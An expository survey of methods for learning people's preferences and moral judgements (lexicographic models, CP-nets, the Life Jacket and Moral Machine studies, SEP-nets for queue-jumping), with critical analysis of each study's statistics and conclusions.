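A lexicographic model ranks features and gives each one a preferred direction, such as "younger is better". The highest-ranked feature on which two outcomes differ determines which outcome is preferred. A model that ranks money above weather fits all three preferences of the woman who would take riches and rain over poverty and sun, whereas no CP-net can entail all three together.

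In a lexicographic model, lower features can never add up to outweigh a higher one. A diner might care more about the main course than about either the wine or the dessert alone, but still give up meat to get both red wine and cake. Her tastes fit a separable network but no lexicographic model. The separable network in which meat, red wine and cake are better allows 48 rankings of the eight possible meals, and only six of these come from a single ranking of the three features.

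Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2010), in *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, study a more flexible version in the form of a tree. In one example, a woman buying a computer prefers any laptop to any desktop. Among laptops, she looks at colour next and prefers yellow to black. Among desktops, she looks first at the type of DVD drive and then at colour, and prefers black to yellow. The tree has the type of computer at the root and a branch for each type, so both the order of the remaining features and the preferred colour can depend on the type. Every feature appears once on each branch, so the tree ranks every pair of computers.

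If the ranking of features is the same on every branch, the tree's order of the outcomes always satisfies an acyclic CP-net with the same tables, because the outcomes in a swap differ in only one feature and that feature's table decides between them. The dinner network's order of the four meals is lexicographic, with the main course above the wine. When dessert is added, the network leaves six pairs unranked, and a lexicographic model ranks them by placing dessert above, between or below the other two features.

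The correspondence can fail if the ranking varies between branches. A diner's choice of dessert might depend on the wine when she eats meat, while her choice of wine might depend on the dessert when she eats fish. Her tree is coherent, but the corresponding CP-net has a cycle. No tree can represent a diner who likes her wine and main course to match, because the order of values at the root can't depend on other features. *Learning Conditional Lexicographic Preference Trees* presents a method that solves this by grouping several features into one.

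#### How many questions a ranking takes

A learner that chooses its own questions can find an unconditional model quickly. With seven two-valued features, seven swaps reveal the directions. The learner then asks for a choice between two outcomes, one favoured by about half the features and the other by the rest. The answer shows which group contains the most important feature, and three such questions are enough to find it. Repeating this for the remaining features brings the total to 21 questions, including the seven swaps. Booth and colleagues' formulas give the following minimum numbers of questions for seven features.

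| | Same preferred values on every branch | Preferred values may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking of features on every branch | 20 | 140 |
| Ranking may vary | 98 | 218 |

So most of the reduction comes from assuming that preferences are unconditional. The VC dimension follows the same pattern. It is 7 for both unconditional lexicographic models and separable networks, and 127 for both trees with conditional preferences and acyclic networks with no limit on parents. A lexicographic model takes more questions to learn than a separable network, which takes seven, because the learner also has to find the priorities.

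The lexicographic assumption also makes every comparison informative, because the model ranks every pair. A learner of CP-nets gets most of its information from swaps. This difference matters for surveys that draw their comparisons at random, because few of those are swaps.

### Learning a ranking from answers

When the comparisons already exist, a greedy learner builds the ranking from the top. Suppose a diner gives these four answers, only the last of which is about a swap:

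- meat-white-fruit over fish-red-cake
- meat-white-cake over fish-red-fruit
- fish-red-fruit over fish-white-cake
- meat-red-cake over meat-red-fruit

The learner first looks for a feature where the diner chose the same value every time the two meals differed on it. Only the main course qualifies, since it differs in the first two answers and the diner chose meat both times, so it goes to the top. Wine fails because the diner chose white twice and red once, and dessert fails because the diner chose cake and fruit twice each. The learner sets aside the two answers that the main course settles. In the remaining two, wine differs only once and the diner chose red, so wine comes next, with red preferred. The last answer then puts cake above fruit.

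The learner first discounts the meals she chose for the meat and then finds that she prefers red wine. A simple tally of all her choices would have indicated white.

If some ranking fits all the answers, this method finds one without backtracking. It can always rank next a feature that no remaining answer contradicts, because that feature settles some answers correctly and leaves the others as they were. Booth and colleagues extend the method to trees. If the diner chose red wine with meat and white with fish, the learner can place wine below the main course and give it a table with two rows, one for meat and one for fish.

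The method works for every combination in the table except the one where the ranking may vary between branches but the preferred values are unknown and must be the same on every branch. In that case, a choice on one branch can fix a preference between values that must be reversed on another branch. Booth and colleagues prove that this case is NP-complete by reducing weak compatibility for separable networks to it, using a marker variable for each comparison.

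Real answers often contradict each other, and then the aim is to find the model with the fewest mistakes. Booth and colleagues show that deciding whether some model makes at most a given number of mistakes is NP-complete for every class of trees they consider, including the simplest. A computer can still try every model when there are few features. Seven features can be ranked in 5,040 ways and given directions in 128 ways, which makes 645,120 models. Twenty features would make about 2.55 × 10²⁴ models, which is too many to try.

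### The Life Jacket study

*Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas with the Life Jacket Dataset* (Mohsin, Kang and colleagues, 2022) applies these models to a survey. Participants imagine an aircraft that is about to crash with only one life jacket on board, and rank the passengers by who should get it. Each passenger is described by seven features: age, gender, health, income, number of dependents, chance of survival without the jacket, and the increase in that chance with it.

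Mohsin and colleagues recruited 700 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and discarded 27 with noisy data. Each of the remaining 673 ranked two passengers in twelve scenarios, three passengers in four scenarios and four passengers in one. These rankings give 30 pairwise comparisons per person. Participants then scored the importance of each feature from 0 to 10. According to the task description, the whole survey would take five to seven minutes, which leaves less than 25 seconds per scenario.

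The greedy learner in this study is randomised, to cope with inconsistent answers:

1. Start with an empty ranking and all of the participant's comparisons.
2. For each unused feature and each direction, take the comparisons in which the feature differs and calculate the share that agree with the direction.
3. Pick a feature and direction at random, with probability proportional to that share, and add them at the bottom of the ranking.
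4. Remove the comparisons that this choice gets right, and repeat from step 2 until no features or no comparisons are left.
5. Run the whole procedure several times and keep the ranking that fits the participant's answers best.

Step 4 looks like a mistake in the printed algorithm. A comparison that the new feature gets *wrong* is also settled, because no lower feature can change the result, yet it stays in the data and influences later choices. The random choice in step 3 also only weakly favours features that fit well. The shares for a feature's two directions add up to 1, so even a feature that fits perfectly has only a one in seven chance of going first. The learner therefore depends heavily on the repeated runs in step 5.

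Mohsin and colleagues compared this learner with four standard ones, each trained separately for every participant. For the greedy learner, they tested accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, each time fitting a model to 24 of a participant's 30 comparisons and predicting the other six. The last two columns show how often each learner correctly predicted a group's choice, discussed below.

| Learner | Accuracy on training answers | Accuracy on test answers | Group choices, plurality | Group choices, Borda |
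|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy lexicographic | 78% | 62% | 15 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Logistic regression | 79% | 64% | 18 of 29 | 11 of 29 |
| Decision trees | 82% | 64% | 10 of 29 | 16 of 29 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 84% | 65% | 11 of 29 | 18 of 29 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 90% | 64% | 11 of 29 | 18 of 29 |

The more precise figures for the greedy learner are 78.2 per cent in training and 62.2 per cent in cross-validation. Mohsin and colleagues also tried all the lexicographic models for each participant, and on average the best one agreed with 79.8 per cent of that participant's answers.

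#### Whether people decide lexicographically

Mohsin and colleagues infer from the 79.8 per cent that people may well have lexicographic preferences, because the best model does far better than a random guess. But the best of 645,120 models would do so even if the answers were meaningless.

A score of 79.8 per cent is weak evidence of a lexicographic rule, because a model fitted to random answers can match many of them. Suppose every feature has two equally common values and a participant decides each of 30 independent comparisons by tossing a coin. If the ranking of the features is fixed in advance and only the seven directions are chosen to suit the answers, the model will match about 65 per cent of them on average. Choosing the top feature to suit the answers as well raises this to about 70 per cent, and choosing the whole ranking raises it to a rough estimate of 75 to 80 per cent. The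 figures for the survey would be somewhat lower, because its features have more values and so tie less often.

A fair baseline would come from shuffling each participant's answers and repeating the same search. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the fit reflects the participant's priorities.

All five learners predicted new answers better than chance, so the answers weren't purely random. The lexicographic learner came last, though only by two or three percentage points, so the scores don't show that people decide lexicographically. A tie wouldn't have shown this either, because logistic regression can make the same predictions as a lexicographic model for a person who follows a strict ranking. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, and if each weight is large enough compared with those below it, the sum gives the same order as a lexicographic model.

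The scores do support the more modest conclusion that a simple, readable model loses little accuracy here. That may be because none of the learners had enough data. Identifying an unconditional ranking takes at least 20 well-chosen questions answered without error, and these learners had 24 comparisons, mostly random and sometimes contradictory. Mohsin and colleagues also suspect that more answers per person are needed.

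#### Stated and inferred priorities

Mohsin and colleagues used the importance scores to check whether people's stated priorities match those inferred from their choices. They ranked the features by each participant's scores and compared this ranking with the one in the participant's best-fitting model. The average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.37. With seven features, the two rankings agree on the order of about 14 of the 21 pairs on average.

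Participants gave age and health the highest scores on average, followed by the two chances of survival. Gender and income scored low. Yet in many of the best-fitting models, income and gender ranked above both survival chances. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the survival chances in the scenarios. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that income influenced them.

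But part of the mismatch probably comes from how the model is fitted. If features tie half the time, the bottom three in a ranking of seven together decide fewer than two of the 30 comparisons, so their order in the best-fitting model is almost arbitrary. It would disagree with the stated order even for someone who had reported her priorities perfectly.

Mohsin and colleagues also turned the stated rankings into lexicographic models. The scores measure how much a feature matters but not in which direction, so the researchers tried all the possible directions. These models matched 65.2 per cent of the answers. The best-fitting models matched 79.8 per cent, so the researchers conclude that scenarios are probably better than importance scores for learning someone's priorities.

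The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Both figures come from the same answers used to choose the models, but the best-fitting model was chosen from 645,120 candidates and the stated model from only 128. It is just as misleading to conclude that stated priorities are better because 65.2 per cent exceeds the 62.2 per cent from cross-validation, since the stated models were scored on the answers used to fit them. For the coin-tossing participant, a fixed ranking with fitted directions also scores about 65 per cent. On these figures, the stated rankings could be nearly useless or nearly as good as the inferred ones.

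A fair test would treat both models alike by keeping each participant's stated ranking, fitting its directions to 24 comparisons, predicting the other six, and comparing the result with 62.2 per cent. Asking participants for the directions too would be even better, since "does a higher income count for or against someone?" is an easy question. The stated model would then not need to be fitted to any scenarios, so all 30 comparisons could be used to test it.

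#### Predicting what a group would choose

Mohsin and colleagues showed some scenarios to more than one participant so that they could test predictions about groups. About 25 participants saw each of 28 three-passenger scenarios, and all 673 saw one with four passengers modelled on those of the *Titanic*. The learners trained on each participant's other answers and predicted that participant's ranking for the shared scenario. A voting rule then picked a winner from the predicted rankings, and the prediction counted as correct if the rule picked the same winner from the participants' real rankings. Plurality picks the passenger with the most first places. With three passengers, the Borda rule gives two points for each first place and one for each second, and picks the passenger with the most points.

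Errors in individual models might cancel out in a vote, and every learner predicted the right winner for the *Titanic* scenario. Guessing would get about 10 of the 29 scenarios right, and most of the learners did clearly better than that under the Borda rule. But when the rule changed from plurality to Borda, logistic regression fell from 18 correct predictions to 11, while the neural networks rose from 11 to 18. If a model had captured people's priorities, its accuracy probably wouldn't depend so much on the voting rule. With only 29 scenarios, such swings are probably mostly chance, and the results don't establish which learner is best for groups.

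Conditional trees can also represent voters' preferences in elections over several connected issues, which Lang, Mengin and Xia study in *Aggregating Conditionally Lexicographic Preferences on Multi-Issue Domains*. Mohsin and colleagues warn that their own participants don't represent any population and that nobody should deploy a model learned from the data as an ethical AI.

### Weights learned from the Moral Machine

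The best-known source of answers to such dilemmas is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18.3 million of these answers from 1.3 million people to learn a weight for each feature, rather than a ranking or a table.

An outcome in their model has 23 features, such as the number of girls or of elderly men spared, and whether those people were crossing legally. Its utility for a person is the sum of these features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. The probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *z* is Φ(β · (*x* − *z*)), where β is the person's list of weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This probability is 50% when the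 utilities are equal and approaches certainty for the better outcome as the difference grows. For each person, the learner picks the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

Weights suit these dilemmas because the number of lives varies. If a child has weight 3 and an adult weight 2, the model spares one child over one adult but two adults over one child. A lexicographic model with age at the top would spare the child however many adults were on the other side. In the Life Jacket survey only one person gets the jacket, so this difference didn't arise. But a plain sum of weights can't express dependencies. A child adds the same amount whether or not she crossed on a red light, unless the model has a separate feature for that combination.

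The difficulty is again the amount of data, since visitors gave about 14 answers each and the learner has to estimate 23 weights. In a simulation with ten features, Noothigattu and colleagues measured how often the learned weights of 20 simulated voters led to the same winning outcome as their true weights. This accuracy was 84.3 per cent with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 per cent with 100. The figures aren't comparable with the 62 to 65 per cent from the Life Jacket survey, because they measure a collective outcome and the simulated voters followed the model exactly.

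To decide quickly in an emergency, the system averages everyone's weights and picks the outcome with the highest average utility. On the real data, this choice matched a Borda vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of cases with two alternatives and 95.1 per cent with ten. So averaging loses little, but the test doesn't check the individual models against further answers from the people they represent. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate individual models.

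#### Borrowing from other people's answers

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, make up for the shortage by pooling people's answers. They assume that each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the average of a group, such as a country. The model estimates the group's distribution and everyone's weights together. If a person's eight answers never involve a doctor, the model starts from the group's average weight for doctors. It also estimates which weights are correlated, so if people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, an answer about infants changes the estimate for pregnant women too.

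Kim and colleagues trained the model on each person's first eight answers and tested it on the next five, with groups of 4 to 128 people. Accuracy improved as the group grew. A version that learned each person's weights separately didn't improve, because it couldn't use other people's answers.

Pooling can work less well for people whose priorities are unusual, because the model treats them as similar to the group until their own answers show otherwise, and eight answers may not be enough. Even so, the results suggest trying it on the Life Jacket data, where every learner started from nothing for each participant. A learner that started with the typical participant's ranking and changed it only on good evidence might be more than 62.2 per cent accurate.

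The alternative is to ask each person more questions. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project in which people involved with a food charity in Pittsburgh compared possible recipients of donations. Many made as many as 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. These people knew the subject well and had thought carefully about their answers, so the number of comparisons may not be the only reason for the improvement.

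Edmond Awad, who helped run the Moral Machine, has described its original purpose as purely descriptive, but *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that he and two other team members later proposed using its data to automate decisions. Whether a visitor's few answers reflect a lasting view matters much more for automating decisions than for description.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

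Neither the Life Jacket learners nor the Moral Machine models can show whether people would give the same answers again, because both rely on a single round of answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, once each in the first of two studies and twice each in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of patients and features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

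When nearly everyone agreed about a comparison, individuals were also consistent, departing from their own usual answer at most 1 per cent of the time in the second study. On controversial comparisons, they did so 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average across the two studies. People changed their answers more often when they took longer to respond and when they found the comparison difficult. Kim and colleagues had found a related pattern in the Moral Machine data, where people took longer over the dilemmas for which the researchers' model gave the least certain predictions.

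*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the newest and largest study of this kind. It covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons between kidney patients described by eight features. Participants changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when several features favoured each patient. Easy questions therefore get the most reliable answers but reveal little about priorities, because they don't set features against each other as the least consistently answered questions do.

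If someone departs from her usual answer in 15 per cent of hard comparisons, no model can predict more than about 85 per cent of her answers to them. The Life Jacket learners were far less accurate than that, so inconsistency alone probably doesn't explain their results, although people who rush through a survey may be less consistent than the kidney participants. But even three or four inconsistent answers out of 30 would outnumber the comparisons that decide the bottom of a ranking.

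Some of the changes may be more than slips. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that a person's models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. They then split participants at the median on two measures, how consistently they answered repeated questions and how closely their models agreed. The 147 people who were stable on both relied on relatively few features, and came to rely even more on the most important one. The 153 who were unstable on both seemed to use many features and to keep changing how much weight they gave each one.

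This suggests that a lexicographic model may suit some people much better than others, which an average over all participants would hide. However, random answers also make a fitted model spread importance over many features, so some of the second group may have been careless. The second group's answers were also harder to predict. When a separate model was trained for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the first. With a single model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was only 5 points, but the error rate for every group was higher than with separate models.

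Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show why someone changed her answer. She may have reconsidered, grown tired or simplified her rule after seeing many cases. They recommend also asking people for their reasons.

Choices from a short survey can't show whether priorities are conditional either. A participant might count dependents in favour of adults, and consider income only when both passengers are equally healthy. Mohsin and colleagues drew their scenarios at random in the hope of capturing such interdependence, but the lexicographic model they tested has a single ranking of features and a fixed preferred value for each. Learning even the simpler kind of conditional preferences over seven two-valued features takes at least 140 questions in the worst case. The study's rules for realistic passengers also prevented children under 15 from having dependents or a high income,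 so a participant who always saves the child will often seem to count dependents against a person. To separate the effects of age and dependents, a survey has to compare people of the same age who differ in their dependents, and then repeat the comparison at other ages.

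## Learning when people accept that a rule is broken

Most people accept some exceptions to the rule against jumping a queue. At a deli, a customer who has dropped his spoon can usually ask for another without queuing again, but someone who wants a sandwich has to wait. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024) collected judgements about such cases and used them to build an extended CP-net. This comes closer to learning a CP-net from moral judgements than the Life Jacket and Moral Machine studies, which fitted rankings and weights to their data.

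### What an ordinary CP-net lacks

A CP-net ranks outcomes, whereas someone who accepts the request for a spoon is judging one act in a situation she didn't choose. In an example from Awad and colleagues, John is first in a queue when someone asks to go ahead of him. At the airport he always refuses, for security reasons. Elsewhere his answer depends on whether he is late.

| Location | John's schedule | Order |
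|---|---|---|
| Airport | on time | refusing better than agreeing |
| Airport | late | refusing better than agreeing |
| Elsewhere | on time | agreeing better than refusing |
| Elsewhere | late | refusing better than agreeing |

An ordinary CP-net would also need a table ranking being at the airport against being elsewhere, but that ranking has nothing to do with John's judgement. Awad and colleagues leave this table empty, as allowed by a variant of CP-nets that Allen proposed in 2013. No chain of swaps then leads between outcomes at different locations, so the network compares John's options only within one location.

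This variant can already represent situations, but people's *evaluations* of a situation are more difficult to represent. Two people may hear the same request and disagree about how badly it would affect those waiting. If six such evaluations influence the judgement and each has 101 possible values, an ordinary preference table needs more than a trillion rows for every situation.

### Scenarios, evaluations and preferences

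Awad and colleagues call their extension a SEP-net, short for Scenario-Evaluation-Preference network. It divides the variables into three sets that don't overlap.

| Kind of variable | Example | Possible parents | What sets its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | location of the queue | none | the situation |
| Evaluation | effect on the last person waiting | scenario and evaluation variables | an evaluation function |
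| Preference | whether jumping the queue is OK | variables of any kind | an ordinary preference table |

Let *X* be an evaluation variable, *u* a combination of values for its parents, and *j* an evaluation value, such as a person's rating of the effect on the last person waiting. The evaluation function ef_*u* turns *j* into a number between 0 and 1. Each *u* has its own function, so the same rating can count in favour of one request and against another.

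The network reaches a judgement in three steps:

1. Fix the scenario variables.
2. Set each evaluation variable to the number that its function returns.
3. Give each preference variable its best value, using the row that matches its parents.

This is the forward sweep with the scenario and evaluations fixed. One outcome ranks above another only if both have the same scenario and evaluations, the functions return those evaluations, and the CP-net over the preference variables ranks the first outcome higher. A SEP-net with only preference variables is an ordinary CP-net.

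The queue study has a single preference variable with two values, "OK" and "not OK". For each scenario and set of ratings, there are only two outcomes to compare, and they form a swap, so the chains, cycles and unranked pairs that make CP-nets difficult never arise. In this form, a SEP-net does the same job as any binary classifier.

The layers come from dual-process theories of moral judgement, which hold that people apply ready-made rules when thinking fast (System 1) and weigh up the case at hand when thinking slowly (System 2). Awad and colleagues propose that people use slow thinking to work out when to override a rule. In a SEP-net, an arrow directly from the scenario to the judgement represents fast thinking, and a path through the evaluations represents slow thinking.

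They distinguish two kinds of slow thinking. In the first, a person estimates who gains and who loses if the rule is broken. In the second, universalisation, the person asks what would happen if everyone felt free to break it. If that would go badly, whoever breaks the rule is claiming a privilege that they couldn't grant to everyone else.

### The queue-jumping survey

Awad and colleagues recruited 407 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2020 and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three queues: at a deli (12 scenarios), for a single bathroom (7) or at airport security (6). In each scenario, someone wants to jump the queue for a particular reason, and participants said whether this was acceptable.

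Participants also answered seven evaluation questions about each scenario. For five of them, they rated how much better or worse off certain people would be, on a scale from −50 to 50: everyone in the queue combined, the first person, someone in the middle, the last person, and the person who jumps. For the universalisation question, they used the same scale to rate the effect if everyone in that situation jumped the queue. For the last question, they rated how likely the scenario was on any given day, from 0 to 100. Half the participants answered the evaluation questions before giving their judgements, and the rest answered them afterwards.

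An appendix to the article lists the judgements separately for the two question orders. Combining them gives these figures for seven of the scenarios.

| Request | Share who accept it |
|---|---|
| Deli: a diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| Deli: a customer has dropped his spoon | 85% |
| Deli: a customer wants a refill of tap water | 56% |
| Deli: a customer wants another soda | 31% |
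| Deli: a customer wants a sandwich | 21% |
| Airport: the flight leaves in 20 minutes | 59% |
| Airport: the flight leaves in 3 hours | 19% |

The appendix appears to give the percentage of people who answered "not OK", because its deli figures are highest for the sandwich case and lowest for the diabetic customer. The shares above are therefore 100 per cent minus the published ones. The published shares also fit a sample of 400 respondents rather than 301, so this part of the analysis may include people who failed the attention check.

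Awad and colleagues considered whether participants might be following a simple rule, such as "you may jump the queue unless you want the main service". The main service is buying something at the deli, using the toilet, or going through security. Under this rule, the diabetic customer could not jump the queue. The rule matches about 56 per cent of the answers in the appendix, slightly fewer than the 58 per cent matched by accepting every request.

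The researchers also take the divided answers as a sign that participants weren't using simple rules, since a shared rule would produce near-unanimous verdicts. But participants could also have disagreed because they each followed a different strict rule. Each participant judged each scenario only once, so the survey can't show whether anyone was personally undecided about the tap water.

### Choosing the arrows

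The three layers determined which arrows were possible. Awad and colleagues then used significance tests at the 5 per cent level to decide which to keep.

The reason for jumping clearly affects the evaluations. The 25 scenarios form 300 pairs, and the ratings differed significantly in 28 to 59 per cent of them, depending on the question. Awad and colleagues make an exception for the welfare of the person who jumps, drawing no arrow to it from the reason. This looks like a mistake, because they report significant differences in that person's welfare for 46 per cent of the pairs, more than for any other question except likelihood.

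The evidence that location affects the evaluations is weaker. Five of 21 tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The researchers drew arrows from location to three evaluation variables: the welfare of the last person, the welfare of the person who jumps, and likelihood.

To test whether the evaluations affect the judgement, Awad and colleagues divided the ratings for each question into four groups, from lowest to highest, and compared the judgements of people in different groups. With 25 scenarios, this gives up to 150 comparisons per question. The difference was significant in 62 comparisons for universalisation and in 17 for the welfare of the person who jumps, when chance would produce seven or eight. They conclude that participants generally thought about the cost to others and not the benefit to the person jumping, and therefore leave that benefit out of the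 judgement's parents.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the tests compare people who judged the *same* scenario and so can't detect the effect of a benefit that everyone recognises. The diabetic customer and the customer who wants a sandwich both want to buy food at the same deli, but 89 per cent of people accept the diabetic customer's request and 21 per cent accept the other's. The obvious difference is how much each customer needs the food.

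The arrow from location to judgement has a similar problem. Participants accepted significantly fewer requests at the airport than at the deli or the bathroom, and Awad and colleagues treat this as evidence of fast, rule-based thinking. But each scenario belongs to only one location, so people may have been stricter at the airport, or the airport scenarios may have given less convincing reasons. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to place the same request in all three queues. Even then, location might affect the judgement through something the evaluation questions didn't cover, such as security.

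The direction of the arrows from evaluations to judgement is also an assumption. Participants may have decided at once that a request was unacceptable and then rated its effects as bad to match. Whether they judged or rated first made no significant difference in any scenario, and the researchers conjecture that people evaluate a situation even if they aren't asked to. But participants could make a snap judgement just as early, while still reading the scenario. With about 65 people in each group, the test could also miss sizeable effects. For example, 24 per cent of those who judged first would let a customer jump the queue to ask about a catering order, compared with 38 per cent of those who rated first, and this difference wasn't significant.

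### One request through the network

Awad and colleagues filled the tables by counting. In the version they call SEP-Table, the evaluation function for a question and a scenario finds the group that contains a person's rating and returns the most common judgement among the training participants in that group. Each evaluation becomes a vote for "OK" or "not OK".

Suppose a participant considers the request for tap water. The group boundaries below come from the article, but her ratings and the resulting votes are hypothetical.

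| Question | Her rating | Group | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the queue | −5 | second lowest | OK |
| First person | −15 | lowest | not OK |
| Person in the middle | −2 | second highest | OK |
| Last person | −8 | second lowest | OK |
| If everyone did this | −30 | lowest | not OK |
| Likelihood | 70 | second highest | OK |

The preference table for the judgement takes the six votes and the location as inputs. With three locations, it has at most 192 rows, compared with a trillion or more for raw ratings. Awad and colleagues describe the filled table as a simple majority rule, so with four votes to two, the network predicts "OK".

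If the vote on likelihood had gone the other way, there would be a tie, and the network would use the more common judgement at that location. That judgement is "OK" at the deli and "not OK" at the airport, according to the figures in the appendix. The direct arrow from location to judgement therefore matters only when the votes are tied. We can't learn much from such a model's accuracy about how often people rely on fast thinking.

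A majority vote also gives some considerations more influence than others without testing whether they should have it. Four of the six votes concern the welfare of the people waiting, and Awad and colleagues found that participants gave similar answers to the questions about individuals in the queue. Universalisation gets only one vote, although it correlated most strongly with the judgement.

### Accuracy against standard methods

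Awad and colleagues tested two SEP-nets by five-fold cross-validation, as in the Life Jacket study. SEP-Table works as described above. SEP-SVM replaces the groups of ratings with a separate support vector machine for each question and scenario, which learns a boundary between two classes.

The standard methods were a single support vector machine, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), XGBoost (which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors) and VORACE (here, an ensemble of 100 neural networks). All ran with default settings.

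| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation across folds | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.70% | 2.61 points | 22 ms |
| XGBoost | 78.70% | 2.27 points | 109 ms |
| SEP-SVM | 78.34% | 2.48 points | 259 ms |
| Random forest | 76.51% | 0.69 points | 303 ms |
| VORACE | 71.66% | 0.91 points | 181,955 ms |
| Single support vector machine | 71.15% | 1.92 points | 6,157 ms |

In the introduction, Awad and colleagues write that their model "outperforms the competitors", but in the next paragraph they claim only that it does better than most standard methods. The results support the second claim. SEP-Table ties with XGBoost and beats the other three competitors, while SEP-SVM comes slightly behind XGBoost. On the F1 score, which combines two measures of error, SEP-Table gets 0.733 and XGBoost 0.731, a difference far smaller than the variation between folds. SEP-Table trains faster,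 but XGBoost's training time of a tenth of a second is short enough for most purposes.

The same inconsistency appears in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, a three-page summary by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025). The abstract says that the model outperforms standard methods, but the text says that SEP-Table matches XGBoost in accuracy. The summary reports no new results.

Both publications omit a useful baseline, a program that ignores the ratings and always predicts the majority's judgement for each scenario. Based on the figures in the appendix, it would be right about 72 per cent of the time, so the ratings seem to add six or seven percentage points. VORACE and the single support vector machine scored slightly below this baseline, which suggests that their default settings suited the data poorly. Awad and colleagues attribute the large gap between SEP-SVM and the single machine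 to specialisation, but these settings may explain part of it.

The researchers also appear to have chosen the arrows using all the answers, including those they later used for testing. This probably made little difference, since its main effect was to drop one question. The SEP-nets' accuracy of 78.7 per cent is not evidence that they work better than the Life Jacket models, which scored 62 to 65 per cent on a different task without any ratings from the participant.

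### What came from the data

The researchers used the data to choose which of the permitted arrows to keep and to fill in the tables. With six questions, four groups of ratings and 25 scenarios, SEP-Table has 600 entries in its evaluation functions alone. In this sense, they learned far more from data than a designer who writes a moral network by hand.

But the researchers supplied nearly everything that gives the entries their meaning. They chose the rule, wrote the scenarios and decided which features of a scenario to record. They also wrote the evaluation questions, guided by their hypothesis that people consider both outcomes and what everyone could agree to. They took the three layers and the direction of the arrows between them from their theory, and did not use an algorithm to search for a structure that might fit the answers better.

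The network needs a person's own six ratings to predict that person's judgement. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, an earlier version of the article, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) defined an evaluation function as an estimate of the evaluation variable's value, such as the harm to the last person in the queue. The 2024 functions instead take the person's rating of that harm as given and convert it into a vote. The 2025 summary describes the support vector machines as predicting evaluation values, but according to the full article they predict the judgement.

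So the fitted network cannot estimate, from a description of a request, how much the request would inconvenience the people in the queue. A robot at the deli would need another way to produce those ratings before it could use the tables.

### New requests and new rules

Every test answer concerned one of the 25 scenarios that the models had trained on. The results therefore show how well the network predicts another person's judgement of a familiar request, but not whether it can do so for a new request, let alone a different rule.

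As built, the network can't evaluate a new request. In the 2022 version, Awad and colleagues mention someone who wants to buy a bottle of water without queuing, to help a person who has just fallen off a bike outside. They think this is probably acceptable. But the network has separate evaluation functions for each reason for jumping the queue, and it has none for this reason because no participant judged it. The researchers also recorded whether each person trying to jump the queue wanted the main service and whether they had already waited. These features could apply to a new request, but the final network leaves them out.

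A fairer test would be to fit a single function per question to all the scenarios but one, predict the judgements about the omitted scenario from the ratings alone, and repeat this for each scenario. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that people apply the same considerations to unfamiliar cases. Awad and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could run this test without a new survey.

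The researchers base their own case for generalisation on psychology. They cite earlier studies in which people gave fairly consistent judgements about queue-jumping even in situations they had never seen before. This suggests that people work out exceptions from something more general rather than memorising a list. The researchers suspect many other social and moral rules work the same way, and they expect SEP-nets to suit those rules too. They acknowledge that finding out will take much more experimental and computational work, and that sensitive uses such as health care would need careful modelling.

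Even if this account of people's judgements is right, each new rule would need its own evaluation questions. Awad and colleagues use the rule "no vehicles in the park" to show that people readily make exceptions for ambulances and wheelchairs. The question about the last person in the queue would not apply to this rule. The questions about overall welfare and universalisation would, but their existing functions are tied to particular reasons for jumping a queue. A researcher would first have to fit one function per question to all the queue scenarios together, and could then test how well those two functions predict judgements about vehicles. Other rules may depend on considerations that the queue survey did not cover. In another of their examples, taking coffee grounds from a colleague's desk may be acceptable if the colleague would consent.

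In 2024 Awad and colleagues were also working on using their data for automated planning, in which a program chooses a sequence of actions. They wanted an agent to find the most acceptable way to break a rule, as well as judge other people's requests. Such an agent would have to evaluate many actions that no participant has rated. It would also follow popular opinion, since Awad and colleagues say their work addresses what people *think* is right or wrong, not what *is*.

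## Learned and hand-written networks compared

Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, propose writing an artificial agent's ethical principles into compact models such as CP-nets, rather than having the agent learn them. They reason that an ethical theory ranks possible decisions by priority, much as a person's preferences do, so the same tools may work for both. The models have to be compact because an agent can't store a ranking of every possible outcome.

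Constraints suit an ethics of duty, in which an action is permissible if it satisfies every constraint and obligatory if no other action does. Weighted constraints suit utilitarianism, since minimising a total penalty is equivalent to maximising a total benefit. CP-nets suit ethical theories that rank actions without measuring how much better one is than another, and they can represent judgements that depend on context.

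As an alternative, they consider training a program on dilemmas and their solutions, but they raise two objections. The program may be unable to explain why it judged one action more ethical than another. Its judgements also depend on the training data, which may be biased or too narrow.

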